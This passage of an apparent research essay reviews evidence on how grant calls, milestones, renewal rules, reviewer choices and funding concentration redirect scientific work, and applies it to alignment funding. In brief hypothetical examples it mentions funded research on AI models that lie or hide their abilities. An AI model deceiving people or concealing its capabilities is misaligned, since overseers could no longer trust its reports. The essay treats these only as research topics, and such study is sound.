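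Over the five years after a call, applicants moved towards its topic by 0.123 standard deviations more than the matched non-applicants. This is a small shift, enough to take a scientist from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile if similarity scores follow a bell curve. Rejected applicants alone moved by 0.116 standard deviations, almost as much. Mancuso and Broström compared winners directly with rejected applicants and found a difference of −0.016, which was not statistically significant. Winners didn't publish significantly more papers either, so extra papers on other subjects can't have hidden a shift towards the call's topic. But with only 152 winning applications, the comparison could miss a modest effect of the money.

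If the calls caused these shifts, they steered many more people than the grants did. There were seven rejected applications for every successful one, and the rejected applicants moved about as far as the winners. Mancuso and Broström think the rejected applicants shifted because of the work of applying. To write a proposal, scientists have to read about the topic, develop a plan and find collaborators. By the time they are rejected, they have already done much of the work of switching, and another funder may pay for the rest. In support, Mancuso and Broström cite a study by Ayoubi and colleagues of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme, who published more than comparable non-applicants whether or not they won.

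They compare the calls to prizes, which can influence many people who don't win them, and suggest that funders who accept this could relax their control over grantees. But the applicants presumably did this work because they hoped for a grant, so the Swedish result is no evidence that a call with less money would have attracted them.

Selection could produce the same pattern without any influence from the call. For example, a materials scientist might start experiments on a new battery material in 2009, then apply to a 2011 call on energy materials because it suits that work. If the first battery papers come out in 2012, the publication record shows a shift towards the topic just after the call, whether or not the scientist wins a grant. But the scientist would have published the same papers without the call.

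Matching on past publications can't remove this problem, because unfinished work doesn't appear in them. Mancuso and Broström also tested for differences in trend before the calls and found none, but that test can't remove the problem either. The shift is also small enough for a minority of applicants to account for it. If one applicant in eight was already going to shift by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't shift at all, the average would be 0.125 standard deviations. Mancuso and Broström argue that this is less likely with narrow calls than with open ones, where applicants can propose whatever they are already doing. However, in the 2026 version they say they don't claim to have definitively separated the effect of the call from selection.

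They did check whether the shift was larger among applicants whose proposals passed the foundation's first screening, assuming these applicants had put in more effort. It was somewhat larger, which fits their explanation but would also happen if the proposals that passed came from people already working on the topic. A funder could test this better by sending personal invitations to a random half of the eligible scientists and following both halves. The two groups would have the same plans on average, so any difference in their later work would come from the invitation.

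Selection might also hide an effect of the funding. If panels prefer nearly finished projects, winners will soon be looking for a new topic while some rejected applicants are still working on the call's topic. Young male winners did tend to move away from the call compared with rejected applicants, but this is weak evidence, from one of many subgroup comparisons.

Another possibility is that grants hold researchers to their proposals only loosely. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that they often changed direction between winning a grant and publishing. They did so after failed experiments, chance findings and conversations with collaborators, and many were able to because their grants left them room. One researcher compared funders to trains, which can only reach a fixed destination, and jeeps, which can explore.

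### Targeted grants and ordinary grants

The other studies lack Myers's comparison between winners and losers of the same competition. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience in Britain, matching those with targeted grants to those with response-mode grants. They used citation-based topics to compare the mix of subjects in each person's publications before, during and after the grant. Recipients of targeted grants changed their mix more.

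*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* (2026), from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), makes a similar comparison in Norway and Switzerland and finds no clear difference. Topics changed gradually under both kinds of grant, and on a similar scale. A 2025 conference abstract by Brady, Traag and colleagues, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, appears to describe the same project. It reports over 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes and over 80,000 from 70 others, though those totals also include a Danish foundation.

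*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) studies clean energy by comparing recipients of grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with matched scientists. After the award, recipients' publications shifted toward the topic of their grant more than the matched scientists' did. The shift was largest under ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, and smaller under the NSF's general calls.

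| Study | Grants | Compared with | What counts as a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | NIH calls, 4,949 applications | Rejected applicants with equally good proposals | Similarity of papers to the call | Winners move closer to the call |
| Mancuso and Broström | 21 Swedish calls, 1,234 applications | Matched non-applicants; rejected applicants | Similarity of papers to the call | Applicants +0.12 standard deviations against non-applicants; no significant gap between winners and rejected |
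| Madsen and Nielsen | Targeted grants in Britain, 10,475 people with the comparison group | Response-mode grantees | Change in a person's mix of topics | Larger change with targeted grants |
| Popp and colleagues | US energy department and NSF grants | Matched scientists | Similarity of papers to the grant topic | Recipients move closer, most under ARPA-E |
| RoRI | Norwegian and Swiss targeted grants | Response-mode grantees | Change in topics across all of a person's papers | No clear difference |

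Myers, Mancuso and Broström, and Popp and colleagues measured how far researchers moved towards a particular topic, whereas RoRI and Madsen and Nielsen measured how much researchers' work changed. Suppose that everyone with a new grant moves a fifth of their papers to a new subject. Those with targeted grants all move to the subject of the call, and those with response-mode grants scatter. A study of the amount of change would find no difference between the groups, although the funder had steered everyone with a targeted grant. RoRI's null result therefore doesn't contradict the shift that Popp and colleagues found.

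The measured effect of a call also depends on which papers the analyst counts. Suppose a group publishes twenty papers in the four years before a grant, three of them on the call's topic. During the grant it publishes another twenty, and the only ones on the topic are the five that acknowledge the grant. A funder who checks only those five will find them all on topic. Across all the group's work, though, the topic's share has risen from 15 to 25 per cent, and the funder has gained two papers on the topic rather than five, because the group would probably have written three anyway. Similarly, RoRI found that papers acknowledging targeted grants had a more distinctive focus, while the same researchers' wider output shifted much less.

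Neither explanation settles the disagreement between RoRI and Madsen and Nielsen, since both compared how much researchers' publications changed. Their results may differ because the programmes they studied differ. RoRI notes that funders use the label "targeted" for schemes with very different aims and designs, and an average over all of them could hide a few that shifted researchers' work a lot. The energy results fit this explanation, since ARPA-E explicitly tries to bring in scientists from outside clean energy. But ARPA-E also sets milestones and selects projects in its own way, so the larger shift can't be attributed to recruitment alone.

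Myers and the Swedish study are harder to reconcile, because both compared winners with losers on closeness to the call. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the NIH, biomedicine or Myers's similarity measure may be unusual. Myers's comparison is better evidence of what money does, since budget differences between institutes have little to do with an applicant's plans, whereas Mancuso and Broström had to match winners and losers on observable traits. But their study covers more fields, and it includes any shift that winners and losers share, which Myers's comparison of the two groups can't detect. If applying moved everyone at the NIH by the same amount, and winning then moved the winners a little further, both studies could be right.

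### When the grant ends

Myers's 2019 article reports that both the extra papers and the shift in topic fade after four to five years. The total value of a grant in Myers's data is nearly five times its first-year value, which suggests that grants ran for almost five years and that the shift faded at about the time the money ran out. Madsen and Nielsen similarly found that British researchers with either type of grant tended to return towards their original interests when the funding ended.

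Other evidence is less clear. In 2024 slides, Myers says that the redirections persist. The two statements may refer to different lengths of time, since a shift that lasts for most of a five-year grant could be called either persistent or temporary. In Sweden, the shift levelled off from the third year after the call, and the data end at the fifth. A lasting shift there would fit the selection explanation fairly well, because people who were going to change topic anyway have no reason to go back when a grant ends.

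A temporary shift may be enough for a funder who wants to test whether a deception detector works, since it doesn't matter what the team does afterwards. But a funder who wants to build a research agenda, a set of linked questions that a group pursues over several years, has to keep paying the researchers or persuade others to take over, because people who leave take their experience with them.

### Newcomers

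All five studies measure change in people who had already published. They would miss a doctoral student whose first paper is on the funder's topic, even if a targeted grant paid for the position. Such a student has no earlier topic to return to when the grant ends.

Dugoua (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, asks whether US Department of Energy funding increased the number of doctoral dissertations on energy technologies between 1980 and 2020. Economic models of energy research often assume a fixed number of researchers, so any gain for clean technology is a loss elsewhere. If funding produces new scientists, those models overstate what a field gives up when a funder promotes one topic. But newcomers may not be easy to steer, since earlier work by Dugoua and Gerarden found that new inventors were less responsive than inventors already working on clean energy.

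A field could therefore change considerably even if its established researchers kept working on the same problems. Anyone who tracked only those researchers, as these studies mostly do, would conclude that the funder's calls had achieved little.

### Would alignment researchers be easier to move?

None of these studies covers alignment. The closest they come is a handful of Swedish calls on software, data and cybersecurity, which Mancuso and Broström pool with calls on medicine and materials. We can therefore only infer how switching costs in alignment compare with those in biomedicine.

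Alignment researchers can probably change topics more easily than laboratory scientists, partly because they need less new equipment. A researcher who moves from testing whether models lie to testing whether they hide their abilities can keep the same computers, much of the same code and often the same models, while a virologist who changes organism may need a different laboratory. This advantage disappears if the new topic requires access to a company's strongest models, because the researcher then needs the company's permission as well as the funder's money.

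Some alignment topics are also much easier to move between than others. Interpretability and behavioural experiments share tools and training, so people can probably move between them within months. A theorist who works on agent foundations might need years to become good at training and probing large models. A call for experimental work would then attract mostly researchers from other experimental topics, and few theorists.

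Many people in the field are also early in their careers, so they have less experience to lose by moving. But the senior scientists whom funders now hope to bring in from outside, such as the mathematicians Coefficient Giving's new institute is meant for, would be giving up decades of skill and reputation. Myers knew of no grant whose purpose was to let a laboratory change its focus. An institute that paid mathematicians while they learned a new field would come close to such a grant.

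Money may influence researchers' choice of topic less in alignment than in biomedicine. Researchers who chose a topic because they think it will prevent a disaster may refuse a large grant to leave it, yet switch without being paid to if a funder's argument convinces them. Funders also have to compete with AI company salaries for people who could work at those companies, so the sum needed to attract them to a topic may have little to do with how hard it is to learn.

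Shifts in research topics could last longer in alignment because its funding is concentrated. The British scientists who returned to their old interests presumably found somebody to pay for them. An alignment researcher whose old topic has lost the support of the largest philanthropic funder has fewer other funders to apply to. In a chapter of *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (Madsen, 2021), Madsen and Kaare Aagaard suggest that a funder's most effective tool may be deciding not to fund certain topics. This would apply more strongly in a field with one dominant funder than in one with many.

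The same concentration might weaken the effect that Mancuso and Broström think they found. The rejected applicants they studied could take their new plans to other funders, but alignment researchers have fewer funders to try. More importantly, the effect depends on people applying, and the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety take no general applications, so they give out much of their money without rejecting any applicants.

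## What milestones, renewal rules and measures do to research

A call for proposals mostly affects which projects researchers start. Once they have a grant, they also have to think about what the funder will want to see at the next review and when that review will be. A team that must show results within eighteen months may avoid a question that would take five years to answer, even if both the team and the funder think it is the better question.

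The evidence on these pressures comes from studies of American biologists, energy projects, drug companies and Australian universities. The studies vary widely in how well they separate a rule's effect from other influences.

### Grants that tolerate early failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit, supports biologists for five years at a time and urges them to take risks. It often renews this support, and it gives scientists it drops two more years of funding. The standard NIH grant, the R01, lasts three to five years, has more specific aims, and stops immediately if the renewal fails.

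In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used this contrast to test whether scientists explore more when early failure does them little harm. They tracked the work of 73 scientists who received HHMI support in 1993, 1994 or 1995, following them through 2006. They compared these scientists with two groups on NIH grants: 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects.

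The HHMI scientists published twice as many papers in the most-cited 5 per cent of their fields as the prizewinners did, and three times as many in the top 1 per cent, according to MIT News. Compared with the MERIT group, they published about as many papers in the top 5 per cent and 50 per cent more in the top 1 per cent. Their papers' keywords were also about 10 per cent more varied than the prizewinners', a modest difference, and the researchers accept that keywords are an imperfect sign of originality.

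If the HHMI scientists were taking more risks, they should also have failed more often. They did have more failures, but these made up no larger a share of their output. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study found that they published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, and 39 per cent more papers in total.

Selection could explain much of the raw gap, because HHMI chooses people it expects to do outstanding work. The smaller gap with the MERIT holders, who were also a select group, fits this explanation. To reduce the effect of selection, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how much each group changed rather than where it ended up. Suppose an HHMI scientist went from two top papers a year to five, while an NIH scientist went from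 one to two. The final gap is three papers a year, but the gap was already one at the start, so HHMI support can explain at most two. After adjustments of this kind, the HHMI scientists had about twice as many papers in the top 1 per cent as the NIH scientists, down from three times as many.

These adjustments, like those in the Swedish study of calls, can't account for unfinished work that HHMI may have known about when it chose people. HHMI support also combines freedom, a long horizon and prestige, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tolerance for failure. Azoulay called the study "the first word on the topic, not the last", and said it didn't imply that the NIH should turn itself into HHMI.

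### Do renewal reviews penalise risk?

The HHMI comparison leaves open whether NIH review discourages risk or HHMI merely encourages it. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) looked for a penalty on risk within the NIH, using 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. They estimated how risky each grant's research was from the papers its first cycle produced, then checked whether the NIH renewed the grant, controlling for investigator, grant and institution characteristics.

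| Sign of risk | Gap in renewal rate between the riskiest and safest tenth | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results, whether hits or flops | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Papers that disrupt earlier work rather than consolidate it | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| A turn away from the investigator's own past work | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

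On the first measure, these figures imply that about 46% of the safest grants won renewal, compared with 37% of the riskiest.

This is an association, and some of it may have little to do with reviewers' attitudes to risk. A grant that produced many flops counts as risky on the first measure, but reviewers may have turned it down because it went badly. The measure based on turning away from past work doesn't have that problem, since a scientist can change direction and succeed. But a scientist who has changed direction may be less interested in renewing the old grant, and public NIH data don't show who applied unsuccessfully.

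On the other hand, the study covers only projects that had already won funding once. If reviewers also reject risky proposals at the start, the full penalty for risk is larger. Novel research had higher renewal rates, so reviewers didn't object to everything new. Research can be novel without being risky. For example, a routine experiment on a newly discovered protein may be almost certain to work.

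A penalty for risk can be justified, since risky projects fail more often and scientists can be overconfident about their own ideas. But Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think this one is too large. It was larger in novel areas of research, where exploration is likely to be most useful. And among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often. This suggests that reviewers held risky work to a higher standard, since one might expect grants renewed under the same standard to turn out about equally useful. The evidence is only suggestive, because a few spectacular successes could raise the average for risky grants even if the standard was the same.

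The newer study therefore supports the older one on an important point, that scientists on ordinary NIH grants seem to face a penalty that HHMI scientists largely escape. The newer study doesn't measure how scientists respond to that penalty. The nearest evidence is a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, in which 78 per cent said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands didn't constrain them. That figure is self-reported and may be too high, since respondents had no reason to understate how much they would change.

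### Stopping, redirecting and rewarding work

Some funders step in well before renewal. At ARPA-E, the US energy agency whose grants were associated with the largest shifts in topic in the last section, staff review each project's milestones and work plan every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government. If a project fails to progress, its ARPA-E manager can end it quickly, Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports.

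A missed milestone need not end a project, though. Suppose the hypothetical deception programme requires a detection rate of 90 per cent by month eighteen, and a team has reached 70. The manager could stop the grant. If badly labelled recordings caused the shortfall, the manager could instead redirect the work, giving the team six more months and better data. The manager might also give another $2 million to a rival team that reached 92 per cent.

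These uses require the manager to know different things. Stopping the grant makes sense only if 70 per cent at month eighteen is good evidence that the method won't work. To redirect the team, the manager has to understand why it fell short, which takes technical knowledge and regular contact. Rewarding the rival is a good idea if a higher score means a better detector, but once money depends on the score, teams will work to raise it. The threat of losing the grant creates some of the same pressure, and gives applicants a reason to promise milestones they know they can reach.

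In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how its staff managed projects. Staff often revised projects, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to strong performance. This suggests they used milestones mainly to limit losses and repair projects, and less often to reward success.

Projects that staff shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects of a similar final size. A project cut from $3 million to $2 million, for example, tended to do worse than one that had $2 million throughout. Goldstein and Kearney see this as evidence that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make public research funding more productive.

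That is plausible, but the cut itself may have caused some of the damage. A team that loses a third of its budget may also lose its best engineer and drop the experiment it had been working towards. To find out, the agency would have to keep fully funding a random selection of the projects that staff wanted to cut.

Stopping projects early can be very valuable if staff choose well. Suppose a funder has $30 million, and each project costs $1 million in its first year and $2 million after that. The funder can pay for ten projects from start to finish. If it ends half of them after the first year, it can start fifteen for the same money. If each project has a one-in-ten chance of success, fifteen projects produce 1.5 successes on average instead of one. But this assumes that the funder never stops a project that would have succeeded. If it stops a third of those, the gain disappears. Mistakes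 are probably more common with unfamiliar approaches, because nobody knows what normal first-year progress looks like.

We can't tell from ARPA-E's record how often its staff make this mistake. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, point out that a single success can justify many failures in such a programme, and that short-term counts of patents and publications can't capture these rare successes. They also describe stricter milestones at DARPA, the defence agency on which ARPA-E is modelled. Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, made more use of go/no-go milestones, which ended a project if the team missed them. Over the same period, the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers halved. Tether was also moving the agency towards applied military work, so the milestones may not have been the cause.

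### When results arrive too late to count

Drug companies don't depend on grants, but patents give them a deadline. A US patent lasts twenty years, and a company usually files for it before testing the drug on patients. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) asked in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* whether this deadline leads companies to neglect cancer treatments that take a long time to test.

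To win approval, a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. This takes much more time if the patients already have good prospects. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show the difference. A company paid for one, which tested a treatment for cancer that had spread and took three years. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for the other, which tested a treatment for early-stage cancer and took eighteen years.

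If a company files its patent when the trial starts, a three-year trial leaves seventeen years of protected sales and an eighteen-year trial leaves two. In a simplified version of their model, a drug that takes t years to test is worth the following to the company:

(bᵗ − b²⁰) / (1 − b),

where b is the value it places on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. Patients go on benefiting after the patent expires, so the drug's value to society is sᵗ / (1 − s), where s is society's equivalent of b. With b at 0.9 and s at 0.95, lengthening the trial from three years to eighteen reduces the drug's value to society by 54 per cent and its value to the company by 95 per cent. Even a patient funder should prefer the quicker drug, other things being equal, but the company's preference is far stronger.

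The pattern of trials fits this. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread, about 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, and fewer than 500 on prevention. About 10 per cent of patients whose cancer has spread survive for five years, compared with about 70 per cent of those with localised cancer. This pattern alone doesn't show that slow testing puts companies off, since early-stage cancer might be scientifically harder to treat, or there might be less demand for treatments.

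Leukaemias and lymphomas offer a way to check this, because regulators accept blood-cell counts and related measures in these cancers as surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for survival. Trials can therefore be short even when patients will live for many years. Regulators based 92 per cent of drug approvals for blood cancers on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53 per cent for other cancers.

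Blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and among blood cancers, patients with good prospects did not have fewer trials than the rest. Among patients with very poor prospects, for whom a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. That counts against the idea that blood cancers are easier to study, although something else about the milder ones might attract researchers. Patients seem to have benefited too. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both deadly and milder blood cancers, while in other cancers the gains were mostly among the deadliest, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015).

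An early measure can therefore widen a field, because it lets people working on slow problems show progress before the deadline. A renewal date may affect a scientist much as an expiring patent affects a company, since results that arrive afterwards don't help to win the renewal. In the study, public funders also favoured quick trials, though less than private funders did. For each ten-point rise in the five-year survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 per cent, and the number of private ones by about 13 per cent.

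### Paying for each paper

In 1995, the Australian government began counting publications in a formula for funding universities. Each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061 over the next five years, according to LabOnline's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* describes how many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it.

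Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) reported a result that became a standard warning about measures. Australia's share of the papers in a major citation index had risen by 25 per cent in a decade. Meanwhile, its citation impact fell from sixth among eleven rich countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept growing. Butler attributed this to a system that rewarded the number of papers with little regard for their quality.

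Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before the government changed the formula, so the change could explain at most why the gap later widened.

Average impact can also fall without any loss to science. If a country publishes 100 papers that receive ten citations each, and a new incentive adds 25 papers that receive four each, the average drops from 10 to 8.8 while total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,100. Whether this is an improvement depends on the resources the extra papers used, including time that could have gone to better work.

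van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that after Australia introduced evaluation and performance-based funding, both its share of the world's research and the quality of that research went up. They couldn't find good evidence of a decline even when they reconstructed Butler's own data.

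Their results are a good reason to stop citing Australia as proof that counting papers ruins research. They are weaker evidence that counting papers improves research, because nobody knows how Australia would have done without the formula. A comparison with Norway, whose formula takes account of quality, hasn't settled the question either. One article concluded that Norway's approach worked better, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* replied that the article's own evidence supported the opposite conclusion.

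### When a measure helps

Blood-cell counts helped because scientists and regulators had good reason to believe the counts tracked survival. Many surrogate measures lack that support. Levels of PSA, a protein in the blood, tend to be higher in men with more extensive prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers PSA won't necessarily slow the disease.

Companies have a reason to use a doubtful surrogate if it brings a drug to market sooner, and regulators have often let them. *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* describes how American and European regulators began accepting unvalidated surrogates in the mid-1990s. Only a third of the trials in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers*, and 12 per cent of those in breast cancer, used overall survival as their main endpoint. A common alternative is progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the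 disease getting worse, which the same review describes as very often a poor guide to overall survival. *Cancer medicines* argues that loud criticism of such endpoints has had little effect on trials or approvals. If so, this is close to metric lock-in, and the measure stays in use mainly because it offers the fastest route to market.

Somebody therefore has to pay to validate a measure. Companies have little incentive to do so, because a validated surrogate helps their competitors as much as it helps them. Budish and colleagues, quoted on the economics website Econlib, say that federal support for the Framingham study was probably important in establishing surrogates for heart disease. A funder that plans to tie grants to a measure has a similar reason to pay for validating it.

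Letting people overrule the measure also helps. ARPA-E's staff could extend a project that had missed its target for a good reason, which isn't possible under a formula that only counts papers. But human judgement doesn't guarantee that unusual work will survive. NIH renewals depend heavily on expert reviewers, and riskier grants still had lower renewal rates.

Validation will probably be the hardest of these conditions to meet in alignment. Cancer researchers can wait ten years and see how many patients survived, but nobody can yet test a lie detector on the future models it is meant for. In the meantime, a low score is a weak reason to end a team's grant, though it is a good reason for the programme manager to ask the team what went wrong.

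## How the choice of grantees shapes a field

A field can change direction even if every researcher keeps doing the same kind of work. Suppose 40 groups study deception in AI models, half through interpretability and half through behavioural experiments, and each publishes five papers a year. A funder then gives grants to eight interpretability groups and two behavioural ones. If the funded groups grow to ten papers a year and the others shrink to three, interpretability's share of the papers rises from 50 to 61 per cent, although no group has changed its method. The gap will probably widen, because larger groups train more of the students who will apply for the next grants.

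Most of the research on calls for proposals followed individual scientists, so it would miss this kind of change. The funder may not notice it either, because it may only have asked experts to pick the best proposals, without knowing that they tend to give some kinds of work lower scores.

### What reviewers mark down

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for such tendencies in a real grant competition. An American medical school asked for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists as reviewers, only some of whom worked on the disease, and gave each of them 15 proposals at random. Reviewers scored each proposal out of ten for its likely impact, without knowing who had written it or what the other reviewers thought.

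Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so a consistent gap between specialists' and outsiders' scores must come from the reviewers, not the proposals. Specialists were harsher. Reviewers scored the proposals closest to their own work about 0.9 points lower than those furthest from it.

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's faults. Specialists weren't especially hard on novel work in their own area, as one would expect if they wanted to hold back competitors. An earlier study by Li found the opposite tendency at the NIH, where proposals that cited members of the review committee were more likely to win. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss proposals together, so specialists may be tough on anonymous work in their area but generous to people they know.

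The choice of reviewers affects who wins. Ranking the proposals by the closest expert's score alone, instead of the average of all reviewers, moved a typical proposal by 32 places out of 150. Part of that movement is noise, because one reviewer's score is less stable than an average of fourteen.

The study is better known for its result on novelty. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its subject keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored badly. After the researchers adjusted for topic, the applicant's publication record and features such as length, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel one.

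This is weaker evidence than the result on expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Without adjustments, the gap was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues trust the larger figure because further adjustments hardly changed it. But it comes from 689 of the 2,130 reviews, which would cover roughly 49 proposals if each had the average number of reviews. That is a small sample for a calculation that adjusts for individual topic keywords. Funders also award money based on unadjusted scores, so novel proposals may have lost little in this competition. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of panels that select research and development projects, supports the general pattern. It argues that some novelty increases the share of its requested funding that a project receives, while too much counts against it.

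Neither result shows whether the reviewers were wrong. The medical school experiment measured the scores that would decide funding, but not the quality of the research or any change in its topics. Published papers provide some evidence that caution can be a mistake. Nesvisky (2016) reports that Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that highly novel papers have less impact at first and more later. A funder that checked its reviewers' choices against early citations might therefore conclude too soon that they had been right to avoid novel work.

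### Managers who can overrule reviewers

ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its programme managers, who are technical experts on three-year terms, ignore the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to find out how often this happened. In the study's data, ARPA-E's targeted programmes selected 31 per cent of the 1,216 full proposals they received between 2009 and 2015.

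Goldstein and Kearney identified the projects that managers rescued by working out which proposals would have won if funding had strictly followed reviewers' average scores. For example, one programme on batteries for electric vehicles funded nine of 74 proposals, so any winner outside the nine with the highest average scores counted as a rescue. By this definition, 55 per cent of 165 finished projects were rescues. The figure would have been nearer 69 per cent if managers had ignored the scores, so they used them but did not always follow them.

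Managers tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about. They were more likely to fund a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 than one with three 3s, though both average 3. Having at least one enthusiastic reviewer seemed to be what mattered. Each extra point from the most favourable reviewer was associated with a 16-percentage-point rise in the chance of funding, while the lowest score made no clear difference.

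The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests that other agencies try something similar, by funding some proposals with both high and low ratings or by letting staff bypass the ratings altogether. But split scores may be a poor way to find novel work. In the medical school experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about highly novel proposals than about others. ARPA-E's managers favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score, but Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, and only 2 per cent of reviews used that one. The far more common words "novel" and "innovative" did little to predict whether a proposal would be funded, once its score was taken into account.

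Managers can also consider how projects fit together. Several told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a range of technical approaches, and the battery programme funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that didn't use lithium. Outside reviewers can't easily do this, because each sees only a handful of proposals. A manager who deliberately spreads money across approaches acts much like Kitcher's planner.

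The rescued projects did about as well as the others in the short term. When projects were grouped by average score, the two groups differed by no more than six percentage points in how often they produced a publication, a patent application or a commercial step such as private investment. When they were grouped by minimum score, the low-scoring projects were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of these results. There were fifteen comparisons, so one or two gaps like these could easily arise by chance.

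This doesn't show that managers choose better than reviewers. The comparison is too small to rule out a gap of ten points in either direction and covers only early results. More importantly, it compares projects that only managers liked with projects that both groups liked, and nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down would have done. The study shows that discretion changed who received money, with no obvious loss of short-term output, but it doesn't measure whether the field's topics changed.

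### When most of the money goes to a few people

A funder's preferences have more effect if it gives a large share of its money to a small number of researchers, as many funders do. Madsen's dissertation brings together studies from Denmark, the United States, Britain, Quebec and China, in which about 10 per cent of researchers and institutions typically receive 40 per cent of the funding. Funders have moved towards fewer and larger grants, and some of the NIH's best-funded researchers have held more than eight grants at the same time.

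Giving much of a field's money to a few people can also concentrate it on a few topics, since most researchers stay within a narrow area. Suppose ten people in a field of a hundred receive 40 per cent of its funding. The field can remain varied if each of them works on a different topic, but if all ten work on the same two topics, those topics get at least 40 per cent of the money, whatever the other ninety do.

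Madsen's *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice* analyzes 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and fifteen Danish funders. It links both the concentration of money and the targeting of topics to less variety in what gets studied. An earlier study of nearly 20,000 Danish grants, Madsen and Aagaard's *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (2020), found that the money went disproportionately to a small elite of researchers and a very narrow set of topics.

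These grant records show who was funded and for what. They are weaker evidence that funders narrowed the research, since a topic may receive many grants because many people already work on it, or because it has recently become more promising. The records also don't show whether the science got better or worse. On that point, Madsen cites a series of studies in which, above a certain level, extra money for the same researcher didn't reliably bring more papers or citations. If that holds generally, funders could spread some of the money more widely with little loss of output.

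Funding can become concentrated even when a field has many funders. Madsen and Aagaard attribute the concentration of Danish research funding partly to funders that have overlapping priorities, all reward past excellence and don't coordinate with one another. Fifteen funders can each make a sensible choice and still end up backing the same people. New donors to alignment could do the same if they all choose the groups with the strongest track records.

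### When a leading scientist dies

Leading scientists might also influence a field by discouraging others from entering it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this effect in the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research.

For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, the researchers found closely related papers using the same text-matching algorithm as Myers. This gave them 3,076 small subfields, which they compared with more than 31,000 subfields built around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, to separate the effect of the death from a subfield's normal rise and decline.

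After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 9 per cent more. The additional papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These outsiders worked on its central questions but drew more on recent research and on ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise.

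The study is therefore evidence that the field's contributors changed, as did the ideas they use and, as far as citations measure it, the quality of their work. But science as a whole may not have gained. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so at least some of their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields, and nobody has estimated what those subfields lost.

The eminent scientists seem unlikely to have kept outsiders from getting grants or publishing papers, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because challenging such a prominent person didn't seem worthwhile. In support of this, the growth in outsiders' papers was about 13 per cent in the subfields of the more highly cited scientists, compared with 4 per cent in the others.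 Growth seemed weaker where surviving collaborators had more influence over grants and journals, but that evidence is less certain, since these subfields may have differed in other ways.

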